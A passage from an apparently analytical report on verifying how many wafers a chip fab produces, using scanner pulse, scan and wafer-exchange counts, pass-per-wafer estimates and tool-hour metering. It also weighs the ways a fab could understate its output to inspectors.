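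ASML plans much larger gains. It demonstrated a 1,000-watt EUV source in April 2025. In February 2026, Michael Purvis, its lead technologist for EUV light sources, told Reuters that the new system could sustain that power under the conditions customers require. Evertiq, citing Reuters, reports that customers could process about 330 wafers an hour on each machine by 2030. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) gives an eventual figure of 400 to 500 wafers an hour.

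The schedule may slip. The roadmap that Tom's Hardware published in 2026 puts a machine that processes more than 300 wafers an hour in 2030 or 2031, and one that processes 330 in 2032 or 2033. A brighter light source alone may not be enough to reach 330 either. Going from 220 to 330 wafers an hour means saving 5.5 seconds per wafer, and under the assumptions here the brighter source saves less than 2. Faster stages and wafer handling would have to save the rest, unless less than 1 percent of the light reaches the wafer and exposure takes up more of the cycle than estimated.

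For an agreement on chip production, a count of scanners becomes a less useful measure of a fab's capacity each year. Nine EUV machines upgraded from 220 to 330 wafers an hour could do the work of 13 or 14 old ones without any new machine entering the fab.

### What the suppliers already record

Cymer has metered its lasers for commercial reasons for nearly two decades. Under its OnPulse service, Cymer maintains the lasers and monitors them remotely around the clock. By July 2008, chipmakers had enrolled more than 900 of Cymer's 3,300 installed lasers (Laser Focus World 2008), and Cymer guaranteed them a lower cost per pulse each year. Cymer later added a real-time display of laser performance and planned to match the data to individual wafers and chips (Cymer 2011). By 2015 it was offering SmartPulse, which reports the laser's main parameters in real time for each field (Cymer 2015).

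Cymer also said that OnPulse customers' costs "scale directly with wafer production". Its announcements don't give the price formula, but the guarantee on cost per pulse suggests that pulses determine at least part of the bill. If so, a fab that under-reported its pulses would underpay, and Cymer has long had a reason to make under-reporting difficult. Inspectors also want to prevent under-reporting, but they would have to get the figures from Cymer, because a fab with hidden output could pay its laser bill in full and show them a false one.

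ASML can also monitor its scanners remotely. According to Gerhardt (2025), *A World-Wide-Secure-Web*, ASML has connected to its machines in customers' fabs since 2005 through secureWISE, a system now owned by the software company PDF Solutions. The system supports all types of ASML equipment, including lithography machines, which need monitoring day and night. ASML can run scheduled data downloads, collect performance data automatically and view a machine's screen, but it needs the operator's approval to control the machine remotely.

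Gerhardt does not list the counters that ASML downloads, but ASML clearly has wafer counts. Maas and colleagues reported that customers had exposed 124 million wafers on EUV machines by early 2023, counting each pass as a separate wafer. They also plotted the best daily and weekly output of any single machine, week by week since 2018, and counted 51 machines that exposed more than half a million wafers in 2022. They needed records for individual scanners to produce these figures, whether the records came over the remote link or from the customers.

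ASML also has financial reasons to follow usage. Its service sales rose in 2024 partly because some customers used their machines more, according to ASML's *Financial performance*, and *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* gives greater tool use as a reason for growth in 2025. The company prices EUV scanners by their productivity, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML looks to increase prices of its Low-NA EUV tools*. Its support staff use monitoring software to find machines that produce less than they should, according to ASML's *Customer support*.

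The fab and ASML can both see how many wafers a scanner handles, and Cymer can see how its laser fires. Gerhardt describes no outside recipient of this data. An agreement would therefore have to involve a company that has promised its customers confidentiality, and the data would pass through a connection protected by firewalls and access controls inside the fab. ASML owns Cymer, so their records are not fully independent of each other.

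Tom's Hardware reports that servicing restrictions forbid ASML to increase the throughput of scanners installed in China by more than 1 percent. The rule doesn't track the scanners' output, but enforcing it presumably requires measuring their speed about as closely as inspectors estimating a fab's output would need to.

### What throws each counter off

Lasers also fire when there is no wafer to print. A scanner measures its own light to keep the dose correct, and a laser may fire between batches to stay stable. There seems to be no public figure for the share of these pulses, so the inspectors would have to get it from the fab. If the fab reports that 3 percent of pulses go to calibration and idling when the true share is 2 percent, the inspectors will subtract too much and underestimate output by about 6,000 wafers a year.

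A change in dose affects the pulse count less predictably than it affects the energy. A fab can raise the dose by making each pulse stronger, which doesn't change the number of pulses, or by slowing the scan, which increases it. The laser described in Nikon Precision's *Light Source Innovations to Enhance Fab Productivity and Lower Cost of Ownership* (2009) could run at 60 to 90 watts, and a chipmaker could adjust the power for each layer. The energy per pulse on a single machine can therefore be up to 50% higher at one setting than at another. The pulse count also depends on the model of scanner. ASML's NXT:2150i has a laser with a higher repetition rate, so at the same scan speed it uses more pulses per wafer than older models.

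A scan count depends on how many partial chips the fab prints at the wafer's edge, though not on the laser. If the hypothetical fab printed only its 60 whole chips, each pass would take 37.5 percent fewer scans than the full 96. If it dropped just ten edge scans, leaving 86 per pass, it could make about 670,000 wafers a year with the same scan total as 600,000 wafers at 96. Skipping those scans would probably lower yield near the rim, but a state determined to hide 70,000 wafers might accept that.

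High NA machines print a field half the usual length, so they need about twice as many scans to cover a wafer. A chip as large as the hypothetical fab's would have to be stitched together from two fields.

Counting wafer exchanges avoids these problems because the handler moves one wafer in and one wafer out whatever the dose, the laser or the number of fields. The count can still be wrong if the scanner loads a wafer and rejects it before exposure, or if it prints two masks on a wafer during one visit, but in either case the scan count would differ from the number expected from the exchanges.

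| Source of error | Effect on pulse count | Effect on scan count | Effect on wafer exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration and idle firing | Too high, by an unpublished amount | None | None |
| Skipping all edge fields | About 37 percent lower | About 37 percent lower | None |
| Changing the dose | Depends on whether the scan slows | None | None |
| New laser or brighter source | Changes pulses per pass | None | None |
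| Half-length fields (High NA) | Changes pulses per pass | About doubles | None |
| Wafer loaded but not exposed | None | None | One too many |
| Two masks in one visit | Counts both | Counts both | Counts one |

None of the counters distinguish product wafers from test wafers or reprints. For example, ASML announced that the High NA scanners at Intel had processed more than a million wafers, but that figure combines wafers used for testing the machines, for research, and for producing some layers of Intel's processors.

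### The scanner's own counter or a separate sensor

The easiest way to count wafer exchanges is to read the scanner's own log. The scanner has to track each wafer's position, so an unaltered log has almost no counting error. But the fab runs the computers that collect the log and could alter it, and a log detailed enough to be useful may include doses and layer names, which chipmakers guard closely.

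A separate sensor would give the inspectors a count that doesn't pass through the fab's software. They could put it on the laser, on the enclosed path that carries the beam to the scanner, or at the opening where wafers enter.

A sensor on a DUV laser or its beam path would detect pulses, the least suitable quantity to count, but scans and wafers could be recovered from the pulses' timing. With the numbers assumed earlier, each wafer produces 96 bursts of 285 pulses, with a short gap after each burst and a longer gap while the stages swap. At 295 wafers an hour, this pattern repeats about every 12 seconds, and each repetition is one pass. Calibration firing should look different because nothing makes it come in sets of 96. SmartPulse's field-by-field data suggests that separating the light by field is practical, although Cymer may use scanner data to match the light to fields.

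For EUV, the equivalent would be a sensor on the drive laser in the subfab. The scanner needs light only while a field passes under the slit, so the sensor may pick up the same pattern. The pattern would be harder to read if the laser keeps hitting tin between fields to keep the source stable.

Anyone with the sensor's raw data could also use the timing to work out the number of fields and the length of each scan, and so infer something about the dose. An instrument that recorded only the number of completed patterns would reveal less.

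A light beam across the opening between the coater-developer and the scanner would register each wafer as the wafer handler moved it through. Using it requires no knowledge of lasers, and it reveals nothing about the process to the inspectors. But it sits in the cleanroom, where a fab will object to extra equipment, and inspectors would have to be sure that the scanner has no other entrance. A sensor on the scanner's light path avoids the second problem, because the scanner can't print a wafer without light, whichever way the wafer got in.

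If a sensor occasionally misses a wafer at random, inspectors can correct for it as long as they know the miss rate. A sensor that misses 0.1 percent of the fab's 9 million EUV passes a year would undercount by 9,000 passes, or 600 wafers. If inspectors compare the sensor with the scanner's log over a million passes, they should find about 1,000 misses, give or take 32, which gives them the miss rate to within about 0.003 percentage points. After correction, the remaining error over the year is around 300 passes, or 20 wafers, far below the 240 wafers that would yield 10,000 chips.

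This works only if the fab kept an accurate log during the comparison. If the fab deleted wafers from the log, the sensor would appear to count too many, and a fab might do this to make inspectors distrust the sensor. Inspectors could instead count a few thousand wafers themselves at the scanner, but a short check would give a much less precise estimate of the miss rate.

### Nine million EUV passes

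The hypothetical fab prints 15 EUV passes on each of 600,000 wafers, or 9 million passes a year. The number of scanners it needs depends on how busy they are:

| Pace of each scanner | Passes a year per scanner | Scanners for 9 million passes |
|---|---|---|
| 220 wafers an hour without a break | 1.93 million | 5 |
| Three quarters of that | 1.45 million | 7 |
| Half a million wafers a year | 0.5 million | 18 |

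Three quarters of rated throughput is close to the best that Maas and colleagues reported. The record week for a machine rated at 160 wafers an hour averaged a little over 2,900 wafers a day, or 76 percent of its rating. In 2022, before the faster model arrived, 51 machines each exposed more than half a million wafers.

The fab also has enough tools to process 70,000 wafers a month, which would require 12.6 million EUV passes a year. At the three-quarter pace, that takes nine scanners. In normal operation each scanner makes a million passes a year, about 2,700 a day, so the nine together could make 4 million more a year. By the same reasoning, the fab needs about 29 immersion scanners for its DUV passes, so a full set of sensors would cover 38 machines.

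A 1 percent undercount of EUV passes would hide 90,000 passes, enough for 6,000 wafers. An exchange counter is unlikely to miss that many by accident, since it would have to miss 27 wafers a day on every scanner. But a fab could hide them deliberately by declaring one scanner out of service and switching off its counter. At 220 wafers an hour, that scanner could make all 90,000 passes in 17 days. The 240 wafers that yield 10,000 chips need only 3,600 passes, which take 16 hours. The sensor therefore needs its own power supply and has to keep recording when the fab reports a scanner down for maintenance.

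## Converting exposures into finished wafers

Even with an exact count of the scanners' passes in a year, inspectors can't tell how many wafers the fab finished. Some passes expose test wafers, some repeat a badly printed layer, and the number of passes each product wafer needs depends on the process and the chip.

### From passes to wafers

*finished wafers = (total passes − passes on non-product wafers) ÷ (passes per wafer × (1 + rework rate))*

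The total number of passes comes from the tool counters. Passes per wafer is the number a wafer needs if every layer prints correctly the first time, and the rework rate is the number of repeat passes divided by the number of first-time passes.

The hypothetical fab's 48 million passes a year, 80 on each of 600,000 wafers, left out testing and rework. Assume instead that the counters record 51.5 million passes, that 2.5 million of them went onto non-product wafers, and that the rework rate is 2 percent. Then:

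*(51.5 million − 2.5 million) ÷ (80 × 1.02) ≈ 600,000 wafers*

Inspectors who accepted neither deduction would divide 51.5 million by 80 and get about 644,000 wafers. Small errors in the deductions matter too. If the fab reports a rework rate of 2 percent when the true rate is 1 percent, the inspectors underestimate output by about 6,000 wafers a year. The error is about the same if the fab attributes an extra half a million passes to test wafers.

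The formula also counts passes on wafers that the fab later scrapped. With the losses assumed earlier, the fab finishes about 585,000 wafers instead of 600,000. Inspectors should make that correction only for scrap they have seen, because a fab could sell wafers that it claims to have scrapped.

The stock of unfinished wafers, about 150,000 in the hypothetical fab, also has to stay constant. If the stock fell by 15,000 over the year, and unfinished wafers were half finished on average, the fab would have finished about 7,500 more wafers than the number calculated from the year's passes.

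A wafer might also get some of its passes in another building. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) report in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that an automated overhead track links two fabs belonging to SMIC, a Chinese contract chipmaker. If the hypothetical fab had such a neighbour without counters, it could print only the 15 EUV passes of each hidden wafer itself and leave the rest to the neighbour. Six thousand such wafers would add less than 0.2 percent to its total passes but 1 percent to its EUV passes. Inspectors therefore need a separate EUV count. They also need to know that the neighbour has no EUV scanner, which is easier to establish because only ASML makes them.

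### What fabs know about rework, test wafers and scrap

A fab's managers can look up all of these rates. Fabs generally split wafers that need rework into a smaller batch, according to the newsletter of FabTime (2021), a company that sells software to fab managers. The software can flag each wafer movement as rework or not. It sorts the other movements into categories such as production, engineering and test, and shows the percentages in one chart.

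Those percentages are reliable only if the fab sets the flags honestly. Outsiders have little to compare them with, because fabs don't appear to publish their rates for rework, non-product wafers or scrap. FabTime gives an example in which a tool spends two of its 12 processing hours on rework, but it chose those numbers to illustrate a formula about delays. The rates used here for the hypothetical fab are assumptions, and a real fab's could be several times higher or lower.

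The rates also change over time, so inspectors could not rely on a single measurement. A presentation at the EUVL Workshop (2018) describes how defects on EUV masks lead to rework. A particle on a mask spoils the same spot on every wafer printed through it, so rework can come in bursts, and an honest fab will sometimes report a month with unusually high rework.

A fab may run fewer test wafers when it is busy. According to FabTime, Jose Garcia of the chipmaker Maxim Integrated remarked that engineers find better ways of working in a supply crunch, such as running fewer of the tests that qualify a tool for production. A fab with hidden orders to fill would have the same incentive. If inspectors measured the share of test wafers in a slack year, they would subtract too many passes in a busy one.

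Inspectors could use the timing of wafers at the scanner as some independent evidence of which exposures to exclude. Carriers normally arrive with 25 wafers, so a group of six is probably rework or an engineering batch. But a fab that knew inspectors were excluding small groups could hide production by running it in small groups.

### How many passes a wafer needs

Each pass normally uses its own mask, so a chip's mask count is close to its number of passes. TSMC doesn't publish its mask counts. At a conference in December 2019, it showed a chart of mask counts for successive processes, scaled so that its 16 nm process equals 1. (Names such as 16 nm label process generations and no longer describe any one dimension.) Cadence, which makes chip design software, pointed out that the actual counts can't be read off such a chart.

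Several analysts estimated the mask counts anyway. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm* measured the heights of the bars and multiplied by an assumed 60 masks for 16 nm. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* also started from 60 masks, while an article on SemiWiki, a website about the chip industry, used its author's own estimates for each process.

| Estimate by | 7 nm | 5 nm | 5 nm without EUV |
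|---|---|---|---|
| WikiChip Fuse | 87 | 81 | 115 |
| AnandTech | 90 to 95 | 75 to 80 | over 110 |
| Cadence | not given | about 75 | over 100 |
| SemiWiki | 78 | 70 | not given |

Much of the disagreement between the estimates of 81 and 70 passes per wafer comes from their starting points, since SemiWiki's figures imply about 54 masks at 16 nm instead of 60. The gap is large for an inspector, because 48 million passes correspond to 593,000 wafers at 81 passes each and 686,000 at 70.

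The number of EUV layers has grown with each generation. TSMC's second-generation 7 nm process used up to four, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology*. For the 5 nm process, AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update* gives up to 14 and SemiWiki about 15. For 3 nm, AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* gives up to 25 and says TSMC exposes some layers twice, so there may be more passes than layers. TrendForce's *Samsung's 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024), citing the trade publication TheElec, gives Samsung's layer counts as 20 for 3 nm, the high twenties for 2 nm, and more than 30 for a planned 1.4 nm process. The range of 10 to 25 EUV passes assumed earlier for real fabs is therefore too narrow for the newest processes.

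Knowing the process generation doesn't settle the number of passes per wafer either. According to James in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*, TSMC went back to a single EUV exposure for some layers in N3E, a cheaper version of its 3 nm process. TSMC said in its 2019 annual report that its N6 process could make the same products as N7 with fewer mask layers, and its website says that an existing chip design moved from N7 to N6 stays the same size. A fab could therefore cut its passes per wafer while its chips kept the same name and dimensions.

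### Multiple patterning

The biggest differences in passes per wafer come from how a fab prints its finest layers. An immersion DUV scanner can't print lines whose centres are much less than 80 nm apart in one pass. WikiChip Fuse estimates that the finest wires in TSMC's 5 nm process are 30 nm apart. An EUV scanner can print lines that close in one pass, but a fab with only DUV has to build up the pattern in several steps, a technique called multiple patterning.

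One method divides the lines among several masks. The fab prints and etches every third line, then repeats the process for the lines in between, so every mask adds a pass. In another method, the fab prints widely spaced lines, coats their sides with a thin film, and removes the original lines, which leaves two thin lines of film for each printed one. Doing this twice, which is called self-aligned quadruple patterning, turns one line into four. Applied Materials' *Advanced Patterning* describes it as one lithography step and two film depositions. This technique makes long unbroken lines, so the fab needs further passes to cut them into segments.

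The number of passes for a single layer therefore depends on the method. James, writing about TSMC's 5 nm process, estimated that lines 30 nm apart would take either quadruple patterning or three rounds of printing and etching, plus a couple of cutting masks. That is three to five DUV passes instead of one EUV pass. A SemiWiki forum post describes a Chinese patent that uses three, argues that four is more realistic, and notes that TSMC's own comparison used five.

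For its process as a whole, TSMC claimed in its conference paper that each EUV layer replaced more than four immersion layers, but the speaker who presented the paper said more than three, according to SemiWiki. WikiChip Fuse's estimates are closer to the speaker's figure. By those estimates, the process uses 81 masks, 15 EUV and 66 DUV, and the same chip would take 115 DUV masks without EUV. The 15 EUV masks therefore replace 49 DUV masks, or about 3.3 each.

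If the hypothetical fab had no EUV scanners, its 15 EUV passes would become about 50 DUV passes by this ratio, and each wafer would need 115 passes. Then 48 million passes would mean about 417,000 wafers instead of 600,000.

In April 2026, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made this kind of conversion for China, which can't buy EUV scanners. It estimated that Chinese companies acquired about 90 immersion scanners in 2024, each able to make at most 2.4 million passes a year. A 7 nm chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and without EUV a fab has to do the dozen or so most critical ones in two or four passes each. That implies roughly 92 to 116 passes per wafer. If every pass ran on those 90 machines, they could make between 1.9 and 2.3 million wafers a year. The institute's own figure was "several million" wafer starts, which is possible if older scanners print the coarser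 layers, but nobody outside the fabs knows how they divide the work.

A fab could also hide output by changing how it patterns a layer. It could tell inspectors that the layer takes four DUV passes, switch to a scheme that takes three, and use the saved passes on extra wafers. Counting EUV and DUV passes separately makes this harder, because the extra wafers also need EUV passes and would push the EUV count above what the declared output requires. To keep both counts consistent with its declaration, the fab would have to cut both kinds of pass in about the same proportion. If it secretly cut one of its 15 EUV passes and four of its 65 DUV passes per wafer, it could make about 639,000 wafers with the passes it declared for 600,000. That would take real engineering work, but TSMC's work on N3E shows that chipmakers do remove EUV passes from a process when it saves money.

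### Two products, then three

When a fab makes several products, each can have its own pass count. In a variant of the hypothetical fab, product A takes 15 EUV passes and 65 other passes, and product B takes 20 EUV passes and 60 others. In one year the counters record 10 million EUV passes, all on product wafers and with no rework.

From that reading alone, the fab could have made 667,000 wafers of A, 500,000 of B, or any mixture in between. Now suppose the other scanners recorded 38 million passes. If *A* and *B* stand for the number of wafers of each product, then:

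*15A + 20B = 10 million*

*65A + 60B = 38 million*

Adding the two lines gives 80(*A* + *B*) = 48 million, so the fab made 600,000 wafers. Solving for each product gives 400,000 of A and 200,000 of B.

The calculated total is much more reliable than the split between A and B wafers. If the EUV counters read 1 percent too high, the total rises by only 1,250 wafers, because the extra 100,000 passes are a small addition to 48 million. But the calculated number of B wafers rises by about 16,000, or 8 percent, because the inspectors can tell B from A only by its five additional EUV passes. That error matters if B yields more chips per wafer than A or more powerful ones.

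The total came out so neatly because both products take 80 passes. Suppose the fab might also make product C, a simpler chip that takes 10 EUV passes and 50 others. The two readings now have three unknowns, and all the rows below fit them exactly:

| Wafers of A | Wafers of B | Wafers of C | All wafers | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 200,000 | 0 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| 300,000 | 225,000 | 100,000 | 625,000 | 525,000 |
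| 200,000 | 250,000 | 200,000 | 650,000 | 450,000 |
| 0 | 300,000 | 400,000 | 700,000 | 300,000 |

If A and B are AI chips and C is a phone chip, the fab could make the 600,000 AI wafers in the first row but declare the second row. The declaration would match every scanner counter and hide 75,000 AI wafers, which is more than three million working chips. The only numerical discrepancy would be in the total, which the fab would overstate by 25,000 wafers. A count of wafers leaving the building would expose this unless the fab padded its shipments with worthless wafers.

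Inspectors could also split the 38 million other passes into those on immersion scanners and those on older DUV machines without the water film. If the products use the two types in different proportions, counting them separately adds a third equation, and three unknowns have one solution again. Each further product needs another reading that separates the products, and a contract manufacturer may have dozens of products in one plant. Memory chips would widen the spread if a fab made them alongside processors. SemiWiki's *Economics in the 3D Era* put the average 3D flash memory process at 42 masks in 2017 and forecast 73 for 2025.

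The mix affects estimates even more when inspectors calculate passes from scans. In a worst-case example from SemiAnalysis' *Die Size And Reticle Conundrum*, a chip of 13.5 by 32 mm needs 1.875 times as many scans per wafer as one of 25 by 32 mm, because two of the narrower chips don't fit side by side in one exposure field.

### Checking passes per wafer without the fab's records

The most direct check is to follow a batch of wafers through its two to four months in the fab and count its passes. Inspectors would then know the passes per wafer for that product, at least for the watched batch, but they would know the rework rate less well. A batch of 25 wafers makes about 2,000 passes, so a 2 percent rework rate means about 40 repeats, give or take six. That leaves an uncertainty of 0.3 percentage points, or about 1,900 wafers a year. Following 40 batches would reduce it to about 300 wafers.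 Both figures understate the uncertainty, because a printing fault usually spoils several wafers at once, so the repeats are not independent.

A fab that knows which batch is under observation could reprint good layers on its wafers and call that rework. Two unnecessary passes per watched wafer would make the inspectors believe that a wafer takes 82 passes instead of 80, and they would underestimate output by about 15,000 wafers a year. Inspectors could make this harder by choosing batches at random and not telling the fab which ones they chose. Fabs engrave an identification code on each wafer with a laser, so a camera at each scanner's entrance could in principle follow every wafer. If the fab copied a code onto a hidden wafer, the cameras would record one wafer with 160 passes. The fab could still hide wafers by reusing the codes of wafers it had scrapped early.

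The number of masks made for a chip provides a check on the number of exposure passes per wafer that doesn't depend on watching production. Every mask belongs to one chip design, and the company that ordered the chip usually pays for the masks, so it should know roughly how many there are. Inspectors could also count the masks stored at the fab. A mask for a small chip can carry several layers and so serve for several passes, but a large AI chip fills the exposure field, so each of its masks holds only one layer. How the fab uses the masks remains uncertain, because some will be spares or outdated versions, and a fab can drop a layer mid-year without telling its customer.

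The high price of masks helps inspectors. SemiWiki calculated that, with masks included, a 7 nm wafer in 2020 cost 18 times as much in a run of 100 wafers as in a run of 100,000, which implies that a full mask set costs about as much as making 1,700 wafers. A fab that showed inspectors an 80-pass process but made hidden wafers with a 76-pass one would need new masks for every layer it changed. That expense would be heavy for 240 hidden wafers but minor for 20,000.

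Inspectors could also cut open finished chips and examine them under an electron microscope, as commercial laboratories already do with competitors' products, to see the number of wiring levels and the spacing of the lines. From these they could work out the fewest passes that any known process would need, which is the number needed for an upper bound on wafer output. They could not tell exactly how many passes the fab used, because fabs can reach the same line spacing by several routes, as the research centre imec notes. Some routes leave traces. Applied Materials describes "pitchwalking", uneven spacing between features that can be a sign of multiple patterning. Rework leaves little or no visible trace.

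If the samples showed only that a wafer needs at least 74 passes, 48 million passes could yield up to 649,000 wafers. The result also depends on who picks the samples. Inspectors could buy chips on the open market so that the fab can't choose which ones they see, but chips from hidden wafers are unlikely to be sold there.

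## Metering the hours of etch, deposition, polishing and cleaning tools

The hours that etch, deposition, polishing and cleaning tools run also limit how many wafers the fab can have made. Inspectors can calculate this limit without knowing the number of scanner passes per wafer, but they need other conversion factors, which are harder to establish.

### The tool-hour bound

Inspectors would first sort the tools into groups of machines that can do the same steps. A group can't work faster than its fastest feasible rate, and each wafer needs a certain number of steps on it, so:

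*wafers made ≤ busy hours × fastest feasible rate ÷ steps per wafer*

Suppose the hypothetical fab has 100 similar etch tools that are each busy 80 percent of the time, which together makes about 700,000 hours a year. Each tool can do at most 90 wafer-steps an hour, where a wafer-step is one wafer going through one step, and each wafer needs 100 etch steps. The fab can therefore make at most about 631,000 wafers a year, compared with the 600,000 it declares.

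Every wafer must go through every tool group, so the group with the lowest result sets the upper bound on the fab's output. The numbers in the table are assumed, except for the polishing rate, which is the top of the range of 60 to 80 wafers an hour that a SemiWiki contributor gave.

| Tool group | Tools | Busy share of the year | Fastest wafer-steps an hour | Steps per wafer | Most wafers a year |
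|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etch | 100 | 80 percent | 90 | 100 | 631,000 |
| Deposition | 120 | 75 percent | 60 | 70 | 676,000 |
| Cleaning | 60 | 65 percent | 250 | 120 | 712,000 |
| Polishing | 30 | 70 percent | 80 | 20 | 736,000 |

If the fab could shorten its etch processes by 10 percent, the etchers could complete 100 wafer-steps an hour and their limit would rise to about 700,000 wafers. Deposition would then limit the whole fab to 676,000 wafers, unless the deposition tools could speed up as well.

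The formula assumes that each step can run on only one group. If ten of the 100 etch steps could also run on another kind of etcher, the fab could move them there, and the 100 metered tools would again have time for about 700,000 wafers. Inspectors would have to analyse overlapping groups together. Romauch and Hartl (2016), in *Capacity Planning for Cluster Tools in the Semiconductor Industry*, describe how planners handle such overlaps with linear programming, a method for finding the best allocation under fixed limits. The planners start from the number of wafers they want and spread the work so that the busiest tool has as little to do as possible. Inspectors would run the calculation in reverse, starting from the metered hours and looking for the largest number of wafers *W* that fits:

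*maximise W, subject to Σᵢ xⱼᵢ μⱼᵢ ≥ sⱼ W for each kind of step j, and Σⱼ xⱼᵢ ≤ Hᵢ for each tool i*

Here *xⱼᵢ* is the number of hours tool *i* spends on step *j*, *μⱼᵢ* is its hourly rate on that step, *sⱼ* is the number of times a wafer needs the step, and *Hᵢ* is the tool's metered busy time. If no step can move between groups, the answer is the lowest figure in the table's last column.

Inspectors also shouldn't meter only one group of tools, because the tightest group can change. Rahman, McCreadie and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing*, analysed two months of records from a fab run by the hard-drive maker Seagate and found that the main bottleneck moved from the deposition of insulating films to inspection steps. They followed only 22 batches on a 200 mm wafer line and ranked steps partly by how long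 wafers waited at them, so the study is weak evidence about which group would be tightest in a plant making AI chips.

When the tightest group changes from month to month, adding up each month's lowest limit gives too low a total. Suppose the etchers have time for 50,000 wafers in January and 60,000 in February, and the polishers have time for 60,000 and then 50,000. The monthly minimums add up to 100,000, but the fab could do 110,000 wafers' worth of both etching and polishing by letting unfinished wafers queue for polishing and catching up on the other steps later. With 150,000 unfinished wafers in the plant, it has plenty of room to do this.

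### Which hours count as busy

SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, has published the E10 standard since 1986. It divides a tool's time into six non-overlapping states. The first two columns of the table follow FabTime's summary, and the third gives what an outside sensor, such as one on a power cable or gas line, would probably show.

| E10 state | What it covers | What an outside sensor would show |
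|---|---|---|
| Productive | Processing product wafers, including rework | Processing |
| Engineering | Experiments on the process, tool or software | Processing |
| Standby | Able to run, but with no wafers or no operator | Idle |
| Scheduled downtime | Maintenance, replacing parts, setup | Off or irregular, with some test runs |
| Unscheduled downtime | Repairs, waiting for them and checking them | Off or irregular, with some test runs |
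| Nonscheduled | Unstaffed shifts and shutdowns | Idle or off |

A sensor can therefore show when a tool is processing, but not whether the work is production or an experiment. The tools' own software has a similar limit. Under another SEMI standard, E116, a tool reports whether it is idle, busy or blocked by an error, either as a whole or for each chamber, according to Kontron AIS's *SEMI E116*. Critical Manufacturing's *E116 Process State Model*, part of a manual for factory software, translates "busy" into "productive". Someone in the fab presumably has to supply any finer distinction.

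A fab could make hidden wafers in hours that it logs as engineering time. E10 describes engineering time as use that is "not indicative of normal production" (quoted in INFICON's *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?*), but an etcher does the same thing to an experimental wafer as to one for sale.

A companion standard, SEMI's E79, defines overall equipment efficiency, which managers use to judge how well a tool performs. Wang and Tong (2010), in *Continuously Improving Methods for Increasing the Running Efficiency of Equipment*, give the formula:

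*overall efficiency = availability × operational efficiency × rate efficiency × quality efficiency*

Rate efficiency is the time a set of wafers should have taken divided by the time it took. FabTime notes that E79 treats engineering time as a loss of operational efficiency, so a fab that logged hidden production as engineering would report a lower operational efficiency, which looks like poor management rather than cheating.

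To get an upper bound, inspectors would count unverified hours as production, as they do with scanner passes. This can overstate output. If 4 percent of the etchers' busy hours went to experiments and test wafers, those hours would account for about 25,000 of the 31,000 wafers between the bound and the declaration.

### Why the bound is loose

Fabs deliberately buy spare tool capacity outside lithography. INFICON's *A New Metric for the Functional Utilization that Drives Cycle Time* explains that most tools need some standby time to recover from variability, such as a breakdown followed by a rush of delayed wafers. Lithography is usually the most expensive area, so fabs tend to keep it busiest and size the other areas around it.

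Hassoun, Kopp and colleagues, including an Intel engineer, built a model fab on this principle in *A New High-Volume/Low-Mix Simulation Testbed for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2019). It has 1,054 tools and makes two products, in 632 and 374 steps. The last column below multiplies the paper's two averages. This assumes they measured utilisation as a share of available time, which seems right because one set of lithography tools reached 98.5 percent utilisation.

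| Area | Time available | Busy when available | Busy share of all hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | 86.2 percent | 85.6 percent | 74 percent |
| Plasma ("dry") etch | 88.5 percent | 84.1 percent | 74 percent |
| Thin films | 85.3 percent | 81.9 percent | 70 percent |
| Wet etch | 89.0 percent | 78.2 percent | 70 percent |
| Insulator deposition | 80.4 percent | 82.8 percent | 67 percent |
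| Polishing | 80.0 percent | 71.2 percent | 57 percent |

The hypothetical fab's figures of 80 percent for etch and 70 percent for polishing are therefore on the high side. The model shows how low such figures can go for ordinary reasons, since its ten least used sets of tools each needed only one machine but had a second as a backup. It can't show that lithography really is the constraint, because Hassoun and colleagues designed it to be, and nobody measured the model's values in a working plant.

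If inspectors knew only how many etchers the hypothetical fab owned, they would have to assume that the tools never stopped, and the bound would be 788,000 wafers. Metering the hours lets them exclude idle time, but a tool with spare capacity can still work slowly while it is busy. Wang and Tong point out that when few wafers are waiting, a tool changes recipes more often and can't keep its slowest internal step fully occupied. In their illustration, a tool running one recipe continuously finishes a wafer every 155 seconds, but the first wafer after a change takes 205. If the recipe changed every five wafers, the work would take about 6 percent longer. A fab with hidden orders could group wafers by recipe and process about 6 percent more of them in the same metered hours.

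Older data suggest that the slack can be much larger. Dataquest (1989), a market research firm, reported that tools of all types averaged 46 wafers an hour after allowing for the time they were unavailable. That was 82 percent of the most they could process in the fab and 62 percent of their rated speed. Together, these percentages imply that running tools reached only about three quarters of their rated speed, so multiplying running hours by rated speed would overstate output by about a third. The figures are nearly four decades old, but INFICON also puts typical overall efficiency in a wafer fab below 50 percent. If tools were busy 80 percent of the time and their overall efficiency was 50 percent, they would be running at about 63 percent of their theoretical rate, ignoring faulty wafers. The tool-hour bound would then be 60 percent above real output. The hypothetical etchers run at 95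 percent of their fastest rate, so that example understates how large the error can be.

Much of the slack in the tool-hour bound comes from chambers that are out of action while the tool is busy. Etchers and deposition tools usually have several chambers around a central robot, and SEMI's *Being "Idle" to Make Money* (2018) mentions four, six or more. If the hypothetical etchers have four chambers each, and one is out of action for a tenth of the busy hours, the bound is 2.5 percent, or about 16,000 wafers, too high. Metering each chamber would remove that error.

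Metering chambers still wouldn't show how well the fab schedules them. Romauch and Hartl consider tools with two load locks, the small airlocks through which wafers enter the vacuum. Each batch occupies one lock, so at most two batches can be inside at once. In their example, three chambers process three wafers that take six time units each and three that take five. The chambers finish after 12 units and stand idle for a twelfth of the time. Repeating that schedule 30 times would take 360 units. With larger batches, the wafers could be divided so that all the chambers finish after 330, and the same tool running the same recipes would process 9 percent more wafers an hour.

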